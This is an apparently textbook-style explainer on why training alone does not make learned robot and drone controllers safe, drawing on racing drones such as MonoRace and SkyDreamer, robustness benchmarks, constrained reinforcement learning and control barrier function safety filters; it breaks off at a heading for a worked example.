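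Swift lost 10 of its 25 races. Eight of those losses, or 32 percent of all races, were due to collisions, four with a gate and four with the other drone. In the remaining two, Swift was slower. It collided with opponents because it had no information about the other drone. It also could not adjust its risk to the state of the race. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, but Swift always flew for the fastest expected time because its reward contained nothing about an opponent.

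Kaufmann and colleagues describe two further weaknesses. Swift was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot who hits something at full speed can fly on and finish if the drone still works. Swift's perception also relied on the track looking the way it did when the team collected its data, so a change in lighting could make the whole system fail. They suggest training the perception models under more varied conditions. A later racing system, described in *On Your Own* (2025), worked under several lighting conditions and did not need motion-capture data for its final tuning.

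### MonoRace and direct control of the motors

Swift raced on its makers' own track, where they could measure everything. The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League removed that advantage. Its race of 11 and 12 April 2025 took place in a hall without motion capture, on a drone that the organizers had built, with one forward-facing camera. Teams could not measure the track precisely. The winner was MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, give a full account of it, which appeared in the journal *Science Robotics* in October 2026. (Some press coverage confuses the dates. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* puts the race in November 2025.)

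MonoRace's policy works one level lower than Swift's, commanding the motors directly with no rate controller beneath it. Its network has three layers of 64 units. It takes in the estimated state, the rotor speeds and the position of the next gates, and outputs four motor commands 500 times a second. Such policies coped badly with delay and realistic aerodynamics in the 2022 benchmark comparison. Bahnam and colleagues reduced the delay by running the network on the flight controller itself, the small processor next to the motors, so a command could go from zero to full throttle in 2 milliseconds. They reduced the modelling problem by fitting the simulator to data from fast flights and then randomizing its parameters, for most networks by 40 percent or more. They also argue that a conventional rate controller behaves unpredictably near the motors' limits, where a racing drone spends much of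 its time.

An early policy that controlled the motors directly switched them almost exclusively between minimum and maximum, and they overheated. Training in a simulator that doesn't model heat doesn't discourage this, so the team added a penalty for large jumps in the motor commands.

Several networks were trained with PPO, and each was named after its best time for two laps on the real quadrotor, so M17 took a little over 17 seconds. The networks differ mainly in how much safety margin their training built in. A real gate has an opening 1.5 metres wide, but in simulation M17 had to pass through an opening of 45 centimetres, and M23, the slowest and most reliable, through one of 40. A network trained to fly through the middle 40 centimetres can be half a metre off and still get through the real gate. M23's reward also stopped increasing with speed above 10 metres per second, while M17's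 had no effective limit.

In the contest against human pilots, MonoRace beat three former world champions in a row. Its drones finished the quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and the semi-final in 16.59, while the fastest human time in any knockout race was 19.14. At these speeds, finishing at all was also a large part of winning. The organizers' results list no finishing time for any of the three pilots in the race he lost to MonoRace, and none for either side in the final.

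### Why MonoRace's drones crashed

M23 completed 38 of its 43 flights, or 88.4 percent. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to development work or hardware. Discounting those failures is fair when comparing networks, but a crash caused by hardware can still endanger people near the drone. M17, which won the time trial for AI teams, completed five of seven flights.

Both of M17's crashes began in the accelerometer, the part of the IMU that measures acceleration. The drone used the IMU and a camera to estimate its position. The camera took 90 pictures a second. A neural network marked the pixels that belonged to gates, and a conventional program found the gate corners and calculated the drone's position from where they appeared in the picture. This calculation relied on a map of the gates, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human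 pilots* reports that MonoRace had no preloaded map. Between pictures, a Kalman filter updated the estimate from the IMU. A Kalman filter predicts the state, tracks how uncertain the prediction is, and corrects it when a new measurement arrives. It is an estimator and is unrelated to a safety filter.

The accelerometer could measure up to 16 times the acceleration of gravity, or 16 g. The policy could produce thrust of up to 7 g, and the vibration of the frame pushed the readings past the sensor's limit. Beyond that limit, the output was often inconsistent, so the error was hard to detect. If a reading is wrong by 5 g for a twentieth of a second, the estimated velocity is wrong by 2.5 metres per second, and half a second later the estimated position is off by more than a metre. In one recorded crash, the estimate drifted during a dive from an upper gate through a lower one, and the drone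 flew into the lower gate because the network relied only on that estimate.

The team added a safeguard. The software continuously predicts the drone's acceleration from the physics model used in training, and compares it with the sensor:

if ‖predicted acceleration − measured acceleration‖ > 22 m/s², use the prediction

While the prediction is in use, the filter also increases its uncertainty, which makes it rely more on the camera. M17 crashed in two of four flights without this safeguard and completed all three flights with it. Three flights are little evidence, but the team also ran the data from the crashed flights through the corrected filter, and its estimate followed the drone's true path into the gate.

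The camera also failed. Its long cable bent under high thrust and touched other electronics, and the interference filled parts of the images with coloured bars and shifted pixels. Across ten flights, the share of corrupted images ranged from 8 to 75 percent. Two flights ended in crashes. In one, the camera stopped working altogether. In the other, three quarters of the images were corrupted, and the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next. Another drone completed both laps with half of its images corrupted.

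Three checks made that possible. The gate-marking network found no gates in the damaged parts of an image, so most of the damage never reached the estimator. A second step discarded corners that did not fit the expected shape of a gate. Finally, the Kalman filter rejected any camera position too far from its own prediction, using the rule

accept if (distance between the two positions)² < 16 × N² × (filter's position variance)

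where N is the number of gate corners in view. More corners make a measurement more credible, so the filter tolerates a larger disagreement. It also tolerates more when it is less sure of itself, which is how the extra uncertainty after an accelerometer fault lets the camera pull the estimate back.

The drone relies on the camera when the accelerometer fails, and on the accelerometer when it lacks good images. But hard thrust caused the accelerometer errors and most of the image corruption, so both sensors were likely to fail in the same manoeuvre. The policy's own commands therefore made its information unreliable, and its training gave it no incentive to reduce thrust, because it had learned to fly on perfect state estimates. Bahnam and colleagues name this as a limitation. The safeguards they describe all protect the state estimate, and none checks the motor commands that the network computes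 from it.

A crash could also cause another by changing the angle of the camera, which sat on a flexible mount and could shift by a degree or two on impact. A 2-degree error moves the apparent position of a gate 10 metres away by 35 centimetres. After a crash or repair, the team flew the track with one of its slower networks, and software then adjusted the assumed camera angles until the gate positions predicted from the map matched those in the recorded images. In simulated tests, this brought the average error below one degree on each axis.

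Simulation gave little warning of any of this. The team ran each network through 100 simulated flights with every physical parameter varied by up to 30 percent. Finishing times closely matched the real ones, and every network succeeded about 90 percent of the time. For M23, the real success rate was almost the same. Despite this match, the simulated crashes could not have had the same causes as most of the real ones. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the training ran in a fast simulator of the physics alone, with no images, because the policy receives a state estimate from a separate system. The simulator had no camera or accelerometer, so it could not show what happens when they fail. The training did prepare the drone for variation in the physics. During the fastest lap, it remained stable even though measured forces and motor speeds at times went outside the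 30 percent range.

The last recorded crash happened without any fault. In a race among four AI drones, MonoRace took off first, flew more than twice as fast as the slowest competitor and came up behind the others. It was the leading system three years after Swift's races, but it still had no way to detect other drones, so it flew into one and finished third.

### SkyDreamer: from gate images to motor commands

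MonoRace depends on a hand-designed estimator, and its policy never learns how that estimator goes wrong. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), members of the same Delft group, tried to merge the estimator and the policy by training one policy to go from images to motor commands. A separate network first reduces each image to a 64-by-64-pixel mask that shows only which pixels belong to a gate.

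| | Swift | MonoRace | SkyDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the policy | Estimated state | Estimated state, rotor speeds, next gates | Gate mask, rotation rates, rotor speeds, next gates |
| What comes out | Collective thrust and body rates | Four motor commands, 500 times a second | Four motor commands, 90 times a second |
| Use of the accelerometer | Yes | Yes, with a physics model as backup | None |
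| Top speed | About 22 m/s | 28 m/s | 21 m/s |

SkyDreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts how its internal summary of the situation will change after each command. The policy practises inside these predictions, 16 steps or 0.18 seconds at a time, so the simulator doesn't have to render images for every practice step. During training, the world model must also reproduce facts available only in the simulator, such as the drone's true position, camera angles and maximum rotor speed, which it can do only if its internal summary contains that information. The trained system therefore estimates these quantities in flight, and engineers can read the estimates to find out what went wrong. Verraest and colleagues gave no penalty for hitting a gate. A collision already ended the simulated flight and any further reward, and they found that an extra penalty only slowed learning.

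SkyDreamer flew 75 laps on small indoor tracks without a crash, in 15 flights of five laps each, although a true crash rate of several percent per lap could still produce such a run. The count leaves out one aborted flight. The software gives the policy a new set of gates each time the estimated position passes a gate, and in that flight a small estimation error prevented the switch. The team moved the switching point 15 centimetres forward and continued. On one of the tracks, they also had to cover a background object that the mask network kept misclassifying as a gate. Both changes are normal in research, but they mean that the crash-free result describes the system after its engineers had fixed two problems on the spot.

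In one flight, SkyDreamer's learned estimates helped the drone adapt as its battery ran down. The maximum rotor speed fell by about 30 percent, to below the training range. SkyDreamer's estimate of the maximum fell too, and the policy changed the drone's path to suit the weaker motors. The drone finished all five laps.

On a larger track with speeds of up to 21 metres per second, five of six flights succeeded. The sixth used a different drone, whose camera angles were outside the range covered in training, and it crashed. Verraest and colleagues give this mismatch as the likely cause. They had measured the angles before take-off, so a rule that grounds any drone outside the training range would have prevented the crash. The same rule would also have stopped the battery flight, in which the drone flew well, so the training range is only a rough guide to where a policy will fail.

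In three of the five successful flights, the drone audibly touched a gate and kept flying. But in the human-versus-AI final of January 2026, again in Abu Dhabi, the AI drone clipped a gate and lost.

All teams in that season's competition flew identical drones that they could not modify, according to TU Wien Informatics' account of a student team, but drones built to the same design still differ slightly. The University of Illinois team arrived in Abu Dhabi for a training phase with working software, but the sensor delays on the drone it received there varied too much, according to the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*. At 28 metres per second, a drone travels almost half a metre in 17 milliseconds, so an image that old shows the view from its earlier position. In MonoRace's simulations, correcting for a delay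 of that size cut the average position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.

### Learning during the flight

All of these policies stop learning before they fly, so their training has to cover every drone and every condition they might meet. The alternative is to keep learning on the real machine. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a drone starts with a cautious policy, trained within seconds in a basic simulator, and improves it in the air.

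The process repeats about every nine seconds. A computer on the ground collects data from the flight and spends three seconds training a small network to predict the difference between the simulator's physics and the drone's actual motion. This network does the same job as Swift's residual models, but for the drone's present condition. The computer then spends six seconds improving the policy in the corrected simulator. Each simulated run is short and starts from a state the real drone has just been in, so errors in the model have little time to build up. Meanwhile, the drone keeps flying with the previous policy.

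Something also has to decide how fast the drone should go. The path through space is fixed, and a single number α stretches or compresses its timing, with lower values meaning faster flight. After each stretch of flight, the software adjusts α to reduce

J(α) = λ₁·α + λ₂·Σ Ψ(predicted tracking error − limit)

where Ψ(z) = ln(1 + exp(κz))/κ, and λ₁, λ₂ and κ are constants. The first term always favours flying faster. The function Ψ is close to zero while the drone stays well within the permitted distance of its planned position, and rises steadily once the distance goes over the limit. The drone therefore speeds up as long as it tracks its path well, and slows down when it does not.

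With this method, a 192-gram quadrotor raised its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. Ren and colleagues then added a 60-gram load, clipped the propeller tips, and finally did both. Each time, the tracking error jumped, then fell sharply after a single update, and the drone settled at a lower top speed. On an inspection route with a fan blowing across it, the time per run fell from 12 seconds to 7.

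In a simulated comparison with the error limit set at 35 centimetres, every version stayed within the limit, including those without the learned correction, but the versions with worse models flew more slowly. So the timing rule kept the drones near their paths, and the better model let them fly faster while staying there.

The rule offers limited protection. Because it is a penalty, a large enough gain in speed can outweigh a small violation. It changes the timing of the whole path and does not check individual commands. In the later flights, the drone also hit a fixed cap of 6 radians per second on its rotation rate, a crude safety layer in the command interface. A policy already commanding the maximum rate has little room to correct for an unexpected disturbance.

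The tests also avoided the problem behind most of MonoRace's crashes, because a motion-capture system gave the drone its position 100 times a second. The error limit applies to distance from the planned path, so it keeps the drone safe only if that path is clear. Ren and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance to future work, but other teams have put a filter between the policy and the motors to keep drones from hitting things.

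## Why is training alone not enough to make a learned controller safe?

A higher penalty for crashing, more varied practice and more tests before release all help prevent a learned controller from crashing, but they are not enough to make it safe. Reinforcement learning still trades some crashes for speed, practice leaves out situations that the machine will meet, simulators omit some of the damage that commands do to motors, and a realistic number of tests cannot show that a failure is very rare. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

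### The price of a crash

Suppose a drone can fly a course in two ways. A cautious policy never crashes and earns a return of 10 on every run. A fast policy earns 11 on the runs it finishes, but it crashes in 1 percent of runs, and each crash costs 50 points. Its expected return is

0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 50 = 10.39

Training maximizes expected return, so it favours the fast policy. Nothing has gone wrong in the algorithm. The engineers can raise the crash penalty, and once it exceeds 89 points the cautious policy wins. But the penalty they need depends on how rare the crashes are. If the fast policy crashes in a fraction p of its runs, the cautious one wins only when

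penalty > (11 × (1 − p) − 10) / p

To make a risk of one crash in 1,000 runs not worth accepting, the penalty has to exceed 989 points, and for one in 10,000 it has to exceed 9,989. With any fixed penalty, some crash rate is therefore low enough to be worth accepting.

A very large crash penalty can also lead a policy to avoid flying during training, because an untrained policy crashes on nearly every attempt and not flying may be the easiest way to a better return. For SkyDreamer, Verraest and colleagues left out the penalty and relied on the future reward that a drone loses by crashing. With their discount factor of 0.997, all the future reward from steady flight adds up to about 333 steps' worth. At 90 commands a second, a crash therefore loses the drone only as much reward as it would earn in about 3.7 seconds of flying.

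MonoRace's training did include a penalty for collisions, which Bahnam and colleagues list as 10 points for all six of their competition networks. The fast M17 and the reliable M23 both earned one point for every metre of progress towards the next gate, so the penalty cancelled 10 metres of progress, which a drone flying at 28 metres per second covers in just over a third of a second. A collision with a gate also ended the simulated flight, cutting off any further reward. Since the penalty was the same for both networks, M23's extra caution came from other settings that people had to choose, such as the cap on the speed that earned reward.

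### Unfamiliar states and compounding errors

A network computes a command for any input, whether or not the input resembles its training data. When a policy imitates an expert, its errors can also compound. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 how bad this can get:

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + ε·T²

Here T is the number of steps in the task, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The bound grows with T² because it assumes the maximum loss at every step from the first mistake onward. A first mistake at step one can add a loss of T, at step two T − 1, and so on. The probabilities of these first mistakes add up to at most εT, and each adds a loss of at most T, so the expected total is at most εT².

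The PR2 arm's trials lasted 100 steps. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the theorem allows up to 10 spoiled steps in such a trial, compared with an average of 0.1 if the robot recovered from every mistake at once. Doubling the length of the task raises the limit to 40. In many real tasks fewer steps are spoiled, because a hand that drifts slightly off course can often come back. The theorem also counts any departure from the expert's action as a mistake, which makes more sense when the robot chooses among a few actions than when it sets a continuous torque. The theorem is more useful for explaining how errors grow than for predicting a particular robot's failure rate.

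The usual remedy is to let the policy act, then ask the expert what the policy should have done in the states it reached. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, showed in 2011 that this can reduce the growth in error from T² to roughly T if the expert can recover from a single mistake with little further error. Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage because the policy practises in the states its own errors lead to. Neither method helps with a change that never occurred during training.

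*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models against such changes. It started from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks on which many of these models score above 90 percent, and varied one factor at a time. The table shows success rates in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Light changed | Objects added or moved |
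|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

These differences barely showed in the original scores. Models with a wrist camera were less affected by changes in lighting, probably because the close-up view changed less. When the team blacked out the outside camera, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of trials. Several models still worked with extra objects nearby but failed when the target moved, which suggests that they had learned the target's usual position more than its appearance.

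Changing the instruction also caused failures. Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the robot had been trained to pick up the alphabet soup, and made similar substitutions elsewhere. Success fell almost to zero. The robot tended to carry out the original task instead, moving competently towards the wrong object.

Newer models do better, but unevenly. *StellaVLA* (2026) averages 85.1 percent on the same benchmark without training on the changed scenes, so it still fails about one trial in seven. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reaches 77.2 percent with a moved camera but only 53.5 percent under changed light, nearly the reverse of the older models' pattern. In another set of simulated tests, *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports that swapping the positions of two objects reduced success to zero on all five tasks, and that reinforcement learning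 on top of imitation did not help.

Tests on real arms show a similar contrast between light and viewpoint. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), cutting the room light from about 300 lux to 27 lowered success from 98 to 92 percent. With the camera view turned by about 13 degrees, success was 22 percent (11 of 50 trials). The light result may overstate the policy's robustness, because dimming a room doesn't necessarily change the network's input much. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), the cameras compensated for a similar cut in room light, and the images barely darkened.

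Most of these failures would be harmless in practice, since an arm that misses a cup usually does no damage. The benchmarks count completed tasks, not collisions, so they give little indication of how often a failure is dangerous. They do show that a high score in familiar conditions is poor evidence of how a policy will perform in unfamiliar ones.

### Commands that suit the simulator but not the motors

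A policy can succeed at its task and still damage the robot by changing its commands too quickly. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) shows this in a task with almost no physics. The policy observes its distance from a target and outputs how far to move. The ideal command equals the distance, but several standard algorithms learned to command large moves in one direction or the other, so the system jumped back and forth around the target.

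MonoRace found that a simulator that does not model heat does nothing to discourage a controller from rapidly switching its motor commands. A real motor's windings produce heat in proportion to the square of the current, so a current that alternates between 0 and 2 amperes produces twice as much heat as a steady 1 ampere, although the average is the same. Rapid reversals also wear mechanical parts. SkyDreamer's first policies switched the motors almost fully on and off, which Verraest and colleagues say overheated real motors or even burned them out.

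Sensor noise makes the jitter worse on hardware. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express this as

speed of change in the command ≤ ‖J·(ds/dt)‖ + ‖J‖·‖dε/dt‖

Here J measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its input, s is the true state, and ε is now the sensor noise. The first term comes from the robot's actual motion. The second term is zero in a noise-free simulator, so a very sensitive network can produce smooth motion in simulation but make the real robot shake.

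Mysore and colleagues' remedy, called CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the training objective:

objective = usual objective − λ₁·‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ − λ₂·‖π(s) − π(s + noise)‖

Here π(s) is the policy's output in state s, and s′ is the next state. The first penalty discourages abrupt changes in commands from one moment to the next, and the second discourages different commands for nearly identical states. The team tested CAPS on a quadrotor whose network turned a pilot's desired rotation rates into motor commands. For comparison, they also flew a conventional hand-tuned controller and Neuroflight, an earlier network whose developers had tried to get smooth behaviour by adding terms to the reward.

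| Controller in real flight | Average error (degrees per second) | Average current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| First penalty only | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Second penalty only | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.3 | 4.9 |

CAPS cut current draw by almost 80 percent compared with Neuroflight, but it followed the pilot's commands less accurately. Its greater advantage may have been consistency, since all ten networks trained with CAPS were fit to fly, whereas only a handful of Neuroflight's were.

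Smoothing the commands after they leave the network looks simpler, but it can go badly wrong. When Mysore and colleagues put ordinary signal filters on the output of a trained network in their simple task, two of the filters caused overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned how the system responds without a filter, and the filter changed that response. (A signal filter only smooths commands and is not a safety filter.)

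Ahn and colleagues' successor, CATS, keeps only the penalty on changes in the command over time. The penalty's strength rises steadily from zero during training, so that the policy can learn the task before it has to do it smoothly. Leaving out the second penalty does less harm than one might expect, because the remaining one can also make the commands for similar states more alike. If two such states can lead to the same next state, it pulls both of their commands towards the command for that next state, and therefore towards each other.

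Ahn and colleagues trained policies in simulation to move a Franka arm's hand to a target and keep it there for one second. Plain PPO got within 10 centimetres every time in simulation but in only 8.3 percent of trials on the real arm, where the hand kept shaking. It was unlikely to do well there, since they used neither domain randomization nor rewards for smoothness, which a team preparing a robot for real use would normally add. CAPS and CATS, which train for smoother actions, raised the success rate to 50 and 72.2 percent, but even CATS got within 5 centimetres in only one trial in six. Smoother training improved the policy, but the experiment still needed a safety layer. To test PPO safely, the team put an impedance controller beneath the policy and scaled down its position commands, and they used both measures with all three methods.

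### What a crash-free test can establish

SkyDreamer's 75 laps without a crash sound like strong evidence of safety. If every lap has the same independent chance p of ending in a crash, the probability of n clean laps in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest crash rate that the test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

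For 75 laps, the limit on the crash rate is about 3.9 percent per lap. At that rate, a drone would have less than a 2 percent chance of completing 100 laps without crashing.

But laps in the same flight are not fully independent, because they share a battery, a camera angle, the lighting and any parts that were slightly loose at take-off. If we treat the 15 flights as the independent trials instead, the same test gives an upper limit of about 18 percent on the crash rate per flight. The flights covered three combinations of track and gate type, with five flights each. For any one combination, a crash rate as high as 45 percent is still plausible after five flights without a crash. The count also excludes a flight that the team aborted. Treating that flight as a failure is debatable because the drone did not crash, but it would raise the overall limit to about 26 percent.

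These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But showing that it is below one in 1,000 flights would take about 3,000 independent flights without a crash, and showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million. The count restarts with each new network. Strictly speaking, it also restarts whenever the lighting or hardware changes, because the calculation covers only the test conditions.

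Simulation can easily supply millions of flights, but they contain only the failures that someone built into the simulator. MonoRace's simulator, for example, did not include camera or accelerometer failures.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

The main reply to the first problem is to stop treating crashes as something that speed can pay for. Researchers usually do this with a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a learning problem by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward and a discount factor. The constrained version adds a cost c, for example 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a budget d:

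maximize the expected return

while keeping the expected value of c(0) + γ·c(1) + γ²·c(2) + … at or below d

A common way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which turns the budget into a penalty that adjusts itself:

objective = expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

The algorithm improves the policy for the current value of the multiplier λ, measures how much cost the new policy incurs, and then updates the multiplier:

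λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The constant η sets the size of each update. The penalty for crashes rises when the policy goes over budget and falls when it stays under.

In the earlier example, suppose a crash earns nothing and has no fixed penalty, so the fast policy's expected return is 10.89. λ keeps rising while the fast policy is over budget, and at λ = 89 the two policies are equally good. The method has found the critical penalty without anyone guessing it, which is an improvement over tuning the reward by hand.

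It still guarantees only an average. With a budget of 0.5 percent, the best solution in the example is to fly fast in half of the runs and cautiously in the other half. On average, this earns 10.445 and crashes once in 200 runs, the most the budget allows. Limits on time are averages too. A policy that may exceed its tilt limit for 0.1 percent of the time can do so for 3.6 seconds in every hour, and those seconds can come all at once, close to a person.

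A constraint in the sense used for safety filters is much stricter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write it as

probability that the system never enters a failure state = 1

Requiring that a controller never crash means setting a crash budget of exactly zero. The Lagrangian method can use a zero budget, but its multiplier then rises after every crash and never comes down, so it cannot settle until the crashes stop. The algorithm also learns about crashes only from the runs it samples. If a policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 100 will almost always contain no crashes, so training can miss rare failures just as test flights can. And because the multiplier rises only after a crash, the policy has to crash during training before the method can correct it.

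Oh and colleagues compared the approaches on a simulated wheeled robot, using two baselines. Constrained policy optimization limits violations by restricting each update of the policy instead of using a multiplier. The other baseline was a standard algorithm with no such limit, for which a violation ended the run. When the robot had to reach a goal among pillars, the constrained method had more violations during training than the standard one. When it had to circle quickly inside a walled square, the standard algorithm had the most. Training with a safety filter that always kept a safe stop available produced no violations on either task in five repeated runs. The constrained method learned more slowly, which probably added to its violations. A wheeled robot is also easy to keep safe because it can stop, whereas a quadrotor in the air has no equivalent option.

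### Where crashes are acceptable

Maximizing expected return can mean accepting a higher risk of crashing in exchange for speed, and in a race that can be the right choice. Each AI team in the Abu Dhabi time trial had 15 minutes on the track, and only its fastest time counted. If M17's true chance of finishing was five in seven, as in its recorded flights, and attempts were independent, three attempts would give it about a 98 percent chance of at least one complete run. A slower network that never crashed would have lost to it. The teams knowingly accepted the risk of breaking drones.

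A safety filter could also have slowed the drone. The fastest line through a course passes close to the gates, but a filter has to keep the drone some distance away from them to allow for errors in its model and in the state estimate. SkyDreamer sometimes brushed a gate and flew on, and a filter that prohibited all contact would probably have forced it onto a wider line.

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not reduce long-run performance compared with the best policy that never fails. A perfect filter changes a command only when the command would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. A racing team may prefer a faster policy that sometimes fails, and even a perfect filter can make that team slower. Where a crash could injure someone, the faster policy was never acceptable, so losing it should not count against the filter.

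## How does a barrier function turn an unsafe command into a safe one?

A safety filter has only a few milliseconds to check what each command could lead to. A control barrier function makes this practical by reducing the check to one inequality in the current state and command. The function h depends on the state and is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

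### The barrier condition

The method applies to machines whose motion fits the form

x′ = f(x) + g(x)·u

where x′ is the rate of change of the state x, and u is the command. Here f describes what the machine does on its own, such as coasting or falling, and g describes how strongly the command affects each part of the state. As the state changes, h changes at the rate

h′ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)·u

The gradient ∇h lists how much h changes with each part of the state. Only the second term depends on the command.

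The oldest result behind the method is Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions*. It says that a machine stays in the region h ≥ 0 exactly when h′ ≥ 0 at every point where h = 0. On the edge, in other words, the machine must not be moving outwards. A filter that used only this rule would do nothing until the machine reached the edge and would then have to change its motion abruptly. Requiring h′ ≥ 0 everywhere would be far too strict, because a drone could then never get closer to an obstacle than it already was. The barrier condition lies between the two:

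h′ ≥ −α·h

The constant α is positive. Consider a robot hand that follows velocity commands almost instantly and must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, so h is its distance from the wall in metres minus 1. With α = 2, the hand may approach at up to 4 metres per second from 3 metres away and at up to 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away. At 1 metre, it must not move any closer.

This keeps the machine inside because the fastest fall the condition permits is h′ = −α·h. At that rate, h follows the curve h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it, and any slower fall stays above the curve. If noise or a modelling error pushes the machine slightly outside, h becomes negative, so −α·h is positive and the condition forces h to rise again. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse for bounded safe sets with a smooth edge. If any controller can keep the machine inside such a set,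 then h satisfies a condition of this kind, although α·h may have to be replaced by a more general increasing function of h.

### The nearest allowed command

At any given instant, everything in the condition except u is a fixed number. If a stands for ∇h·g(x) and b for −∇h·f(x) − α·h, the condition becomes a·u ≥ b. This inequality divides the possible commands into an allowed half and a forbidden half, with a flat boundary between them. The filter then solves

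minimize ½‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to a·u ≥ b

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. Such problems have a single best answer whenever an allowed command exists, and computers solve small ones very quickly. With one constraint and no limits on the motors, the answer is a formula:

u = u_proposed, if a·u_proposed ≥ b

u = u_proposed + [(b − a·u_proposed) / ‖a‖²]·a, otherwise

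The second line moves a forbidden command to the nearest point on the boundary. This changes only the part of the command that lies along a. If a policy commands a drone to accelerate forwards and to the left, and only the forward part is dangerous, the leftward part stays the same.

Each additional obstacle or motor limit adds another inequality. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, show that an exact formula still exists once one knows which constraints are active, meaning that the best command lies on their boundaries. Each added constraint doubles the number of possible combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. The paper's method keeps using the formula for the last known combination, checks at each step whether it still holds, and calls a solver only when it does not.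 Avoiding solvers is useful in aircraft, where engineers would have to certify the solver for every flight condition, and in reinforcement learning, where solving a separate program for every action in many parallel simulations takes too much computation.

### Why a quadrotor needs a higher-order barrier

For a drone near an obstacle, the obvious choice is

h = ‖r‖² − R²

where r is the vector from the obstacle to the drone and R is the distance the drone must keep. The rate of change of this h is 2r·v, where v is the drone's velocity. It does not contain the command, because the rotors change the drone's acceleration, and its velocity and position change only afterwards. So a is zero, and no command can make the inequality true or false. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, describe the same problem in a car that must keep its distance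 from the car ahead. The gap changes at a rate that depends on the two cars' speeds, and a command to accelerate changes neither speed instantly.

Their solution, applied to the drone, uses the barrier condition twice. The first step defines a new function,

ψ = h′ + α₁·h

and the second applies the barrier condition to ψ instead of h:

ψ′ ≥ −α₂·ψ

Written out in terms of h, the second line becomes

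h″ + (α₁ + α₂)·h′ + α₁·α₂·h ≥ 0

where h″, the rate of change of h′, equals 2‖v‖² + 2r·u. The commanded acceleration u now appears, and it appears linearly, so the same quadratic program works.

The final inequality keeps ψ from becoming negative. As long as ψ ≥ 0, h′ ≥ −α₁·h, which is the original barrier condition, so h cannot become negative either. This guarantee holds only if the drone starts with both h ≥ 0 and ψ ≥ 0. The second condition limits the drone's approach speed, so a drone can be well clear of an obstacle and still fail it by approaching too fast.

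The inequality's coefficients, c₁ for h′ and c₀ for h, must be chosen together. According to Ames and colleagues' theorem for higher-order barriers, the equation λ² + c₁·λ + c₀ = 0 must have real, negative roots, which is possible only if c₁² ≥ 4c₀. If c₁ is too small, h can behave like a weakly damped spring and swing below zero before it recovers, which on a drone would mean a collision.

Treating acceleration as the command is a simplification, because a quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The torques that tilt it appear only in the fourth derivative of h. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a filter at the acceleration level leaves the tilting to a separate controller with no safety constraints, so its safety guarantee holds only for a simplified model of the drone.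 Their filter applies the barrier condition four times and outputs thrust and torques. In 300 simulated courses with 12 to 28 obstacles, the drone never collided. It reached the goal in 261 of them and stopped permanently at the edge of an obstacle in the other 39. Three real flights among nine cylinders, with motion capture supplying the drone's state, also ended without a collision. The commands came from a conventional planning controller, so these tests do not show how the filter would work with a learned policy.

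### A worked example

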